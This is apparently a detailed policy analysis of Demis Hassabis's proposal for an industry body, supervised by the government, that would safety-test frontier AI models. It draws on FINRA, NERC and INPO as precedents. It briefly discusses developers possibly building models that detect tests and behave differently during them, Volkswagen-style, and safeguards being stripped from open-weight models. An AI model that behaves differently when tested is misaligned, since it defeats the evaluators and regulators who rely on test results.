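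Hassabis doesn't define a pass either. It would more plausibly mean that a model's safeguards hold well enough against misuse. It can hardly mean low ability, because a model enters the frontier class by scoring well, perhaps on some of the same skills. Somebody must then decide how much safeguard failure is tolerable, and Anthropic and the Commerce Department could not agree on this over a single jailbreak.

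The essay contains no appeal procedure. Under Thomas's design, a developer that disputed a finding would first enter a settlement process aimed at fixing the problem. If that failed, the developer would get a formal decision, which it could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. This process is fair but slow for a product that may lead the market for only a few months, so each stage would need a short deadline.

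Hassabis also does not name a statute that would make the tests binding. Thomas considers legislation essential, because Congress would have to make membership mandatory and give the body's rules legal force. Constitutional limits on private regulators also require the government to approve those rules. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and shield it from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then choose to buy AI only from developers that followed the standards. This would pressure companies that want government contracts, but others could still release a model that had failed the tests.

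Hassabis's target of the end of 2026 was therefore conceivable only for the first phase, and only if the companies and the administration agreed within about five months.

### Reception

The essay won praise from people who often disagree. Kahn lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman among its supporters. Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point for discussion. Such praise falls well short of a promise to accept a compulsory test.

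In 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, asked the Senate for testing before release. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he calls the FINRA model excellent, provided that the body is transparent and independent. Ideally, he wants the tests to be mandatory. He wants the body to be independent of the government as well as the companies, because the US government was considering taking stakes in AI companies and could then profit from the firms it oversaw.

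A reader replied to him that transparency would help developers cheat, as Volkswagen did when it built cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. The body can avoid much of this problem by publishing its rules and results while keeping the test questions secret.

Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model for AI regulation but thinks it may be the closest thing available under this administration. He quotes Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner, who says "self-regulation is not viable", and the analyst Carmi Levy, who calls the plan a "self-serving roadmap". Yoshua Bengio also asked for independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards.

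Nguyen and colleagues are more favourable to the form and think the difficult choices concern other matters. One of their suggestions would strengthen the voluntary phase. Each developer would sign a single agreement covering several years of funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones. Without such an agreement, a company that disliked a verdict could quietly withhold its next model or payment.

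### The reported plan for a body under the SEC

On 17 July, three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. According to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, which was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions.

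The report relies on people who spoke anonymously because the plan was not public. One of them said Trump had not yet reviewed it. A White House official confirmed only that the administration was considering several proposals, and the Treasury did not immediately respond. It remained unclear how the body would test models, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

Bloomberg's account is fairly good evidence that a plan existed, because it names the officials involved and the stage they had reached, but it is poor evidence that the administration meant to carry out the plan. Later articles by Kahn, Thomas, and Nguyen and colleagues all draw on this account, so they do not confirm it independently.

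The choice of the SEC is also debatable. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, but Thomas notes that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises one for the electricity grid. Thomas credits the SEC with unmatched experience with such bodies, but says it lacks the technical expertise and secure facilities to assess hacking or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around CAISI instead. But CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after only about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over on an acting basis.

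The idea briefly had support on both sides of a White House dispute. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks had persuaded him in May to scrap an order for extended government reviews of AI models, which upset Bessent and Wiles. Yet Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's proposal and preferred it to direct government regulation, Kahn reports.

The plan then appears to have stalled. On 3 September, Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described the administration as only "reportedly considering" such a body. Later that month, Bessent told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on a framework for AI innovation and safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. But he also warned lawmakers against "regulatory capture" by the large AI companies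 and against exempting them from liability, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

Bessent could hold both views and still favour a supervised industry body, but expressing them is an odd way to prepare Congress for one. On 25 September Trump ruled Bessent out as his "AI czar", and he has repeatedly argued that more regulation is unnecessary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*. Four days later Trump and the company leaders signed a voluntary accord. By early December the administration had not announced a body under the SEC.

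### Capture by the largest developers

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, in response to the fear that large companies would use the body against smaller rivals. Most developers would be exempt. A startup that reached the frontier would have to take part, but Thomas argues that this would cost little compared with the computing needed to train such a model.

The answer depends on how well the standards body draws the line between frontier and non-frontier models. Large companies with influence over the body could push for a low threshold that would cover rivals still catching up. They could also favour benchmarks on which their own risky models scored poorly, so that those models fell below the threshold. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency set the threshold and limit the body to giving advice. Hassabis could adopt this change without altering the rest of his design.

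Hassabis relies on independent board members, secret tests and outside auditors to prevent leniency towards large developers, which the exemption for small ones does not address. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even a board with a public majority can drift as its public members acquire conflicts of interest. To protect the board, Thomas would require every new independent member to win majorities among both the industry members and the sitting independent members. He wants people whom both sides respect, but the rule would also let the industry block a critic it feared.

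Hassabis's funding proposal is better because no single AI developer could threaten to stop paying. He would charge companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would not remove the conflict of interest altogether, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI.

The companies might also influence which harms the body examines. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes this objection to Google's paper, which separates frontier dangers from the problems of everyday AI. Hassabis's list of tests has a similar focus. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality, and they want reserved board seats for public-interest groups and protected funding for assessing effects on people's rights. Such work could be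 valuable, but a review of up to 30 days gives little time to judge a model's effect on employment, so the body would do better to study those effects separately over a longer period.

### Foreign developers

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that access to the US market is the only reason Hassabis gives for foreign companies to submit their models. Kahn adds that strict US standards could spread abroad, much as regulators in many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines.

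But market access gives the body no leverage in the voluntary phase, when a foreign developer can sell in the US without a review. Even after that phase, a Chinese company would have to show an unreleased model to testers who work with American security agencies, which it or its government might refuse to do. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead. Nguyen and colleagues expect that even US allies such as the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan will be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards.

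The problem became more pressing within days of the essay, when the Chinese startup Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thomas would enforce the rules against such models by barring cloud companies and resellers from offering any foreign model that the body had not certified. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote on them, as foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges already do. He concedes that a determined individual could still get access to a blocked model, so the ban would work mainly on businesses.

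Google hopes other governments will agree to automatically accept models that the American body has verified. Thomas thinks the lasting solution is for each country to test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. This could work between the US and Britain, which both have government testers. It would be much harder between the US and China, because each would have to trust the other's judgement about a technology that both regard as strategic.

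### Open-weight models

Hassabis proposes putting open and closed frontier models through the same process. This is fair to developers, but the same result would mean different things for the two kinds of model. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model can both design a dangerous pathogen, and both refuse when asked. The closed model's developer can maintain and improve the safeguards that make it refuse, but anyone who downloads the open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If the body passes models because they have good safeguards, it would approve an open-weight model that becomes dangerous soon after release. If it instead fails every model with the underlying ability, it would also reject closed models that their developers could run safely.

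The body would therefore need a separate capability limit for open-weight models, based on what they can do without safeguards. This limit would be stricter on open developers, who would probably see it as a sign that their closed competitors had captured the body. The open-source representatives on Hassabis's board could at least contest the limit. Bessent wants more American open-source models to compete with China, which would add political pressure to set the limit high.

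Hassabis's provision for problems after release also works badly for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a flawed version. Thomas would make the companies that run these models responsible. The supervising agency would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those it had cleared. Companies could deploy only registered models and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards or increased any dangerous capability.

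The register would give a hospital or a bank a good reason to avoid an unsafe model, but a criminal who had downloaded one would ignore it. Thomas argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk, which may be true of accidents and careless deployment. His argument is less convincing for deliberate cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are among the main dangers Hassabis wants the body to test for. A review before release helps against those dangers only if the developer submits the model and accepts a refusal, and a foreign developer that gives its model away has little reason to do either.

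## FINRA: a private regulator under federal supervision

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the brokerage industry, where a private body has policed its members since 1939. FINRA writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects their firms and can bar dishonest brokers from the business. Courts have accepted this arrangement largely because the SEC can review or change almost everything FINRA does. An AI standards body that ran compulsory tests would need a supervisor with similar powers.

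### How membership became compulsory

American brokers regulated themselves long before federal regulation began in 1933. In *Smith v. SEC* (2026), a ruling on a FINRA disciplinary case, the Sixth Circuit traced the practice to a 1792 agreement among New York brokers. Congress kept a role for the industry after 1933. The Maloney Act of 1938 amended the Securities Exchange Act to let private associations of brokers register with the SEC, write rules subject to its approval and discipline their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers formed the next year. In 2007 it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to become FINRA, and no rival association has ever existed.

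Brokers did not have to join at first, but they had a strong commercial reason to. The Maloney Act of 1938 let the association forbid its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other, so a broker who stayed out paid the same prices as the public. Congress did not make membership compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public until 1983.

Hassabis's proposed body would also start with volunteers, but he offers them mainly prestige. The brokers' history suggests that a voluntary phase can work but may last for decades, and that joining must give members something outsiders can't get. Thomas's idea of limiting federal purchases to developers that follow the standards comes closest to the old dealer discount.

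### Money, staff and board

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion and operating expenses of $1.22 billion. About two thirds of the revenue comes from regulatory fees, which rise with a firm's income, its trading volume and the number of brokers it employs. Charges for particular services, such as registrations and exams, bring in about a quarter, and exchanges and other regulators pay most of the rest. The budget provides for 3,812 employees, down from 4,382 in 2025 after voluntary buyouts. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered individuals.

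Two of FINRA's financial rules would suit an AI body. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. It budgets as if it will collect none, and its board must separately approve any use of the money, so staff have less reason to fine firms to pay their own salaries. FINRA also aims to hold reserves worth at least a year of spending, so that a member can't threaten it with sudden bankruptcy. Those reserves originally came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market, though, and an AI body would have nothing comparable to sell.

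Nguyen and colleagues note that public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, and the by-laws reserve seats for small, medium and large firms. The government has no part in choosing FINRA's leaders, but the SEC can remove an officer or director for wilfully breaking the law, abusing their position or failing without good reason to enforce the rules.

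### A rule from draft to approval

Some brokerages repeatedly hire people with records of misconduct. FINRA wanted to label the worst of these firms "restricted" and make them set money aside against future claims. In May 2019 it published a draft of what became Rule 4111 and invited comments. It revised the draft and filed it with the SEC in November 2020. The SEC published the filing, invited more comments and opened formal proceedings on whether to approve it. The SEC approved the rule in July 2021, after FINRA had amended it further, and the rule took effect in January 2022.

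FINRA chose the problem and drafted the rule, but it could not put the rule into force by itself. Under the Exchange Act, the SEC has 45 days from publication to approve a rule, reject it or open proceedings, and extensions can bring the total to 240 days. If the SEC misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can also rewrite an existing FINRA rule on its own initiative. Most fee changes take effect when FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them afterwards.

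FINRA's Rule 4111 took 32 months to go from draft to effect, but Hassabis wants to revise his tests every quarter. He also wants to keep them secret, so the body couldn't publish them for comment. FINRA partly solves this problem in its licensing exams for brokers by publicly filing an outline of the topics and keeping the questions confidential. An AI body could ask its supervisor to approve the abilities it measures and the pass mark, then change the tasks as often as it liked. The supervisor would still need to check that the new tasks were about as hard as the old ones, because a model that fails to solve 20 difficult hacking problems might solve 20 easy ones.

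### A case from charge to court

Eric Smith ran a Michigan financial company that owned a FINRA member firm, but he never registered with FINRA. Between 2010 and 2015 he managed three bond offerings and personally raised $130,000 from four investors. The last offering included false or misleading statements about the company's finances. A routine FINRA examination and investor complaints revealed his conduct.

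FINRA's enforcement department filed a complaint, and FINRA's own adjudicators ruled against Smith on every count. They ordered him to repay the $130,000 and barred him from associating with any member firm. No federal official had to approve the charge or the verdict. The SEC then reviewed the decision and upheld it in August 2024. Smith argued in the Sixth Circuit that a private organisation could not discipline somebody who had never joined it. In June 2026, 11 years after the conduct ended, the judges rejected this argument because the Exchange Act gives FINRA authority over anyone who controls a member firm.

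FINRA cannot sue a person who refuses to pay a fine, so the SEC has to go to court on its behalf. FINRA needs less help enforcing an industry bar, because no member firm may employ a barred person.

| Step | What FINRA can do | What the SEC keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Making a rule | Draft it, take comments and file it | Approve or reject most rules, and rewrite existing ones |
| Setting fees | Decide the amount and file it | Suspend the change |
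| Inspecting firms | Examine members and monitor trading | Examine the same firms, and FINRA itself |
| Charging a member | File the complaint without prior approval | No routine part in the decision |
| Imposing a sanction | Judge the case and hear a first appeal | Uphold, reduce or cancel the sanction |
| Expelling a firm by a fast-track procedure | Decide on the expulsion | Review it before it takes effect, if the firm asks |
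| Enforcing a sanction in court | Nothing | Bring the case |

The courts may yet require a larger role. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. Judge Chad Readler wrote that Smith "may well have been entitled to a jury trial in federal court" (Troutman, 2026), but Smith had forfeited the argument by not raising it before the SEC. An AI body that fined developers could face the same problem. One that only tested models would probably be safer, because deciding whether a product may be sold looks less like punishing fraud.

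### The private nondelegation doctrine

The private nondelegation doctrine limits Congress's ability to give government power to a private body. The worry is that people with their own interests, chosen by neither voters nor a president, could make law for their competitors.

Two Supreme Court cases about coal set the limits on private regulators. A 1935 law let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, fix working hours and wages for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the court struck it down because some producers could bind their rivals against their will. Congress then wrote a new law under which boards of producers proposed minimum coal prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. The court accepted that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission. Private bodies may therefore help a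 federal agency regulate without replacing it, though courts still disagree about how closely the agency must supervise them.

#### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

FINRA accused Alpine, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, of misusing customers' money and charging them unfair fees. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion in 2022. While Alpine was appealing within FINRA, FINRA opened a second, fast-track case to expel it sooner. FINRA claimed that Alpine had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

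A fast-track expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC had reviewed it. A firm that can't trade may be out of business by the time it wins its appeal, so later review would have been worth little. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to succeed on this point. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or the time to ask for review had expired. The rest of the case could continue. The third judge, Justin Walker, would have gone much further, arguing that FINRA breaks the doctrine whenever it enforces federal law without the SEC's prior approval.

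FINRA responded with a rule change that delays such expulsions and similarly severe sanctions until the SEC completes its review or the firm gives up its right to one, according to FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*.

The Supreme Court refused to hear Alpine's broader challenge in June 2025. Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine’s Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* calls this a significant victory for FINRA "at least for the time being". That caution is sensible because the refusal reveals little about what the justices think of FINRA. The Justice Department had told them that the case was an "especially poor vehicle for review", because Alpine had already won relief on the delegation point, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

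Alpine lost again in April 2026, when Judge Beryl Howell dismissed its whole complaint. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts and, in AltsWire's paraphrase, found FINRA subordinate to the SEC "at every turn". The remaining count, on jury trials, belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine plans to appeal.

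Firms and brokers are also challenging FINRA in other courts. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) describes a Delaware suit claiming that a public FINRA complaint can cut a firm off from the market before the SEC acts. Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026) reports that a North Carolina judge left a broker's challenge to the Fourth Circuit. FINRA's structure has survived so far, but a body that copied it would likely be sued too.

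#### The horseracing litigation

In 2020 Congress put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. The Authority is a closer precedent for AI than FINRA in one respect, because the FTC had no background in horseracing.

The original law let the FTC check only whether the Authority's rules were consistent with the statute. The Fifth Circuit struck down the law in November 2022 because the FTC could not overrule the Authority's policy choices. Congress amended the law the next month to let the FTC change the rules itself, and three appeals courts then accepted the rulemaking system.

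The appeals courts split over enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority could not investigate, charge and punish people when the FTC reviewed its actions only at the end. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits thought review at the end was enough. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the courts to reconsider. In a new opinion later that year, the Sixth Circuit acknowledged that private enforcement of federal law "appears to cut against the grain", but it also cited earlier rulings in favour of the SEC's model. In Smith's case in June 2026, the same court wrote that FINRA's enforcement power "theoretically might raise private nondelegation problems", but it did not have to decide the question because Smith had dropped the argument.

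#### FCC v. Consumers' Research

The Supreme Court sent the horseracing cases back because of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had decided 6–3 a few days earlier. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) subsidises phone and internet service with money it collects from telecoms companies. A private non-profit prepares the financial projections from which the FCC calculates the charge. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the projections count as approved.

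The challengers said that the non-profit was really setting the charge. The majority disagreed, because the non-profit only makes recommendations and the FCC can change them. The case helps an AI body considerably, because it suggests that courts look mainly at whether the agency has the legal power to decide, and much less at how often it disagrees with its private adviser. But a supervisor that approved everything put in front of it could still pass that test, even though its supervision would be useless.

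### Would the AI proposal pass?

The voluntary phase of Hassabis's proposal raises few problems under this doctrine, because a developer that agrees to a test isn't subject to delegated power. Problems begin once developers must pass the test before releasing a model.

The horseracing cases suggest that the supervising agency must be able to rewrite the tests and thresholds, not just accept or reject them. The agency should also decide when the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If Congress left that decision to the standards body, a private organisation would choose when a federal restriction began.

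A decision to fail a model is harder to handle. Suppose the body fails a model on 1 March and the agency needs 60 days to review the result. After *Alpine*, an expelled broker can keep trading while the SEC considers the case. Under the same rule, an AI developer could release the model on 2 March, and if its weights were open, the review would be pointless. If the developer had to wait, a private body would be keeping a product off the market for two months without any government official's agreement, which is close to what the court stopped FINRA from doing.

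Congress could avoid this by forbidding release until the agency had approved the model, with the standards body only testing it and recommending a decision. That fits *Consumers' Research* well, but it is hard to distinguish from the federal licence that the Trump administration opposes. As a compromise, the body could impose a very short hold, perhaps a week, while the agency decided whether to extend it. Courts might accept that more readily than a refusal with no time limit, although none of these cases settles the question.

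A compulsory slowdown would be the most vulnerable part of the plan. If a board with several large developers on it could order every developer to stop training, it would look much like the coal producers of 1935, who could limit working hours at their rivals' mines. The agency would have to issue the order itself, under a power Congress had defined.

The doctrine also conflicts with what some supporters want. Marcus asked for a body independent of both the government and the companies, but FINRA defended itself in Smith's case by arguing that it acts "subordinately" to the SEC as an "aid". Once an AI body's tests are compulsory, greater freedom from its supervisor would weaken its position in court.

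### FINRA's record

Critics have long said that FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses it of favouring brokerages over small investors, and whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at the biggest firms. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, thinks the fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply.

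The most specific complaint concerns Rule 4111, which lets FINRA label firms as restricted. FINRA labelled none in the first year it had this power. SLCG Economic Consulting, whose clients include securities litigators who sue brokers, looked at public records and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. FINRA may have known things that the public records did not show. Still, it is surprising that FINRA labelled no firms after spending more than two years obtaining the power.

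FINRA has also missed large frauds. In 2009 a special committee of its board examined why its staff had failed to stop Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff. It found that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005, but examiners had doubted that the certificates of deposit he sold fell within their jurisdiction. An AI body with a fixed list of dangers could make the same mistake if its testers noticed something alarming that was not on the list and assumed that someone else was responsible for it.

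FINRA reports a more active record. In 2025 it conducted 970 routine examinations, enough to cover about three in ten member firms if it examined each one once. It barred 187 people, suspended 235, expelled one firm and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. It also points to outside checks on its work, including SEC examinations and Government Accountability Office audits of how well the SEC oversees it. FINRA says it sets fines according to the facts of each case and its published guidelines, and that it puts compensation for harmed customers first.

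These figures show that FINRA does a lot of work, but they don't settle Bennett's criticism. Most of the sanctions fell on individuals, and a count of sanctions can't show whether large firms were treated too leniently. FINRA's board also approved $150 million in rebates to members from 2024 and 2025 fees, about twice the fines FINRA imposed in 2025. The rebates returned fees that FINRA, a non-profit, had collected beyond its needs, but they may soften the punishment for firms that were also fined.

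Alpine and the other firms in court make the opposite complaint, that FINRA is too powerful and too harsh. Both complaints could be right, because a small brokerage can lose its whole business in a FINRA case, while a large bank can treat a fine as an ordinary expense. Every member of an AI body would be closer to the large bank, so the body's designers should worry about Bennett's criticism rather than Alpine's. Refusing such companies market access would hurt them much more than a fine, if the body was willing to do it.

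### Thousands of brokers and a handful of developers

FINRA can lose a member with little effect. Five developers had testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and if those five shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. If one withdrew during the voluntary phase, the body would also lose a large part of what it was set up to test. The multi-year agreements that Nguyen and colleagues propose would therefore matter more for an AI body than for FINRA.

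A small industry also makes it harder to find impartial adjudicators. FINRA uses people from member firms to adjudicate some disciplinary matters, and with 3,200 firms it can usually find someone who knows the business and does not compete directly with the accused. This would be almost impossible with five AI developers, because anyone from another developer would gain if the model failed. An AI body would have to recruit adjudicators from universities, government laboratories and retired staff, many of whom will have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

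FINRA also has an easier question to answer in most of its cases. Smith had already sold the bonds, and a judge could read what he told the buyers. Testers assessing a model before release have to predict what millions of users might do with it, from a sample of tasks that may be the wrong ones. The Exchange Act requires courts to accept the SEC's findings of fact when substantial evidence supports them. A similar rule would keep judges from redoing an AI agency's tests, but it would also make the agency's mistakes harder to correct in court. FINRA's broker exams are its closest equivalent to testing before release, but it has other safeguards too and keeps monitoring the people who pass, as an AI body would need to do with the models that pass its tests.

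The largest difference between FINRA and the proposed AI body is the supervisor. The SEC can examine a brokerage itself, write its own rules for the industry and take over if FINRA fails. The SEC was only four years old when Congress passed the Maloney Act, so a young agency can supervise a private regulator, but the SEC already had legal authority over brokers. The AI body's supervisor has not been named. If CAISI got the job, Congress would first have to give it powers over developers. CAISI would also need a much larger staff, because fully reviewing a disputed test could mean repeating it, possibly for several developers in the same month.

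## NERC and INPO: safety standards in electricity and nuclear power

Two industry bodies deal with physical danger, which is closer to the work of an AI standards body than FINRA's main job of stopping brokers from cheating their customers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes rules to prevent blackouts, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants. NERC went through the two phases that Hassabis proposes, but its voluntary phase lasted 39 years and ended only after a disaster. INPO has never had legal power over its members, but they take it seriously because a bad grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of his peers and raises his company's insurance premiums, and because a federal regulator can close a plant that stays unsafe.

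### Four decades of voluntary rules for the grid

When a power line fails, its load moves to neighbouring lines. If this overloads them, they switch off too, and the failure can spread across several states in minutes. A cascade like this blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and part of Canada in November 1965. The utilities responded by founding NERC on 1 June 1968, according to its chronology. Its members agreed to follow common procedures, but faced no penalty under federal law for ignoring them.

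After New York City lost power in July 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose reliability standards. These would still have been voluntary, and the government never proposed any. After another large blackout, this time in the West in 1996, the western utilities' council started a compliance programme, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*.

On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, starting a cascade of failures that cut power to 50 million people in the US and Canada. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said that either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong, according to ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*. Engineers could rewrite the rules if they were wrong, but if companies were ignoring good rules, penalties would be needed to enforce them.

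The two governments published their findings the next April in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The investigators concluded that the industry's disregard of reliability rules had "contributed significantly" to a blackout that cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to NS Energy's *USA . BLACKOUTS*. They also found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts, as ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports. They recommended mandatory standards under government oversight and funding that would make NERC independent of the utilities.

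ENR judged that the voluntary system had worked reasonably well for 37 years, which seems generous given the blackouts of 1977 and 1996. Even 37 years without a major blackout would have been weak evidence that the system worked, because large cascading blackouts are rare and a utility can neglect the trees near its power lines for years before one happens. A few years of voluntary AI testing without a serious incident would be weak evidence for the same reason.

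### How NERC's standards became law

The Energy Policy Act of 8 August 2005 made reliability standards mandatory and gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over them. FERC set the terms for a national standards organisation in February 2006 and certified NERC under them, according to a FERC filing. In March 2007 it approved the first 83 mandatory standards. They took effect on 4 June, and violators faced penalties from 18 June, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*.

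The first enforceable standards thus came 22 months after the law and almost four years after the blackout, even though NERC already had voluntary standards and decades of experience with them. An AI body that had run voluntary tests for a year or two would have less to build on. For Hassabis's tests to become compulsory quickly, Congress would need to pass the law well before the tests had been shown to work.

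NERC's drafters write a new standard, and its board adopts it and sends it to FERC. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, FERC approves a standard if it is just, reasonable and in the public interest, and must give weight to NERC's technical expertise. If FERC disapproves, it returns the standard to NERC for more work. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem, but does not write the text itself.

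FERC can also approve a standard and ask for a better one. In July 2007 it proposed to adopt NERC's first cybersecurity standards and asked NERC to change them to address specific concerns, according to FERC's *Electric Reliability*. Utilities could then start to comply with an imperfect standard while NERC improved it. This approach would suit AI testing well, because AI tests will always need improvement.

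FERC depends on NERC to write the standards, so a slow or reluctant NERC could delay one that FERC wanted. FERC can at least order a new standard, which puts it in a stronger position than the FTC originally had in horseracing. But Congress would be safer giving an AI supervisor the power to write the wording itself, as the SEC can with FINRA's rules.

NERC enforces the standards under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce them itself. In 2007 violators faced orders to correct the problem and fines of up to $1 million a day, according to ElectricNet's *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007). Yearly adjustments for inflation have since raised the limit. FERC also approves a "violation risk factor" for each requirement, which grades how much a breach would endanger the grid. An AI body would need a similar scale to penalize hiding a failed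 test more heavily than filing a form late.

### INPO's inspections

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated asked for strict federal standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The nuclear companies founded INPO that December. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the US has been a member since, according to INPO's chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026. INPO now has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has.

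INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). INPO matches the industry's salaries, which a government agency usually can't do.

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the fullest outside description of INPO's inspections. The commission was considering whether oil companies should copy INPO. The chapter describes teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other nuclear companies for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. They watched how operators handled simulated emergencies and looked for problems that crossed departments, such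 as managers who ignored warnings. The plant had to reply with a plan for each problem, and INPO checked whether the plant had carried it out.

INPO still visits each plant about every two years, but it now alternates full reviews under the World Association of Nuclear Operators with visits whose size depends on the plant's record. Between visits, INPO staff watch operating data for early signs of decline. An AI body would need this monitoring most, because a developer can change a model far more in two years than an operator can change a reactor.

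### Grades, insurance and the regulator behind them

INPO began rating plants in 1983 and later settled on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5. A grade of 5 means the safety margin is "substantially reduced", according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO tells each chief executive their plant's grade privately after the inspection. At a yearly conference, INPO's president reveals every plant's grade to all the chief executives in a closed room.

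When the oil spill commission wrote its report, about 40% of plants had a rating of 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain himself on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1, and a former chief nuclear officer compared being named to winning an Academy Award. Executives sometimes lent staff to a struggling competitor because an accident at its plant could hurt them all.

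The grades also affect insurance premiums. Most US nuclear companies insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own together. The insurer sees INPO's assessments and charges more for plants with worse grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its coverage. INPO can suspend a member, but by 2007 it had never needed to.

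Under a separate law, the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must help compensate the public, up to a limit, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that this made the owners insurers of each other, and that they "belatedly" realised it after Three Mile Island. His argument is plausible, but it implies that joint liability did little until an accident made people think about it.

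The last source of pressure is the NRC, which licenses and inspects every plant. A reactor in the lowest of the NRC's five performance categories must shut down, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants*. The oil spill commission writes that an INPO grade of 5 also triggers a shutdown, but INPO has no legal authority over the plants, so either the owner or the NRC would have to shut the plant down.

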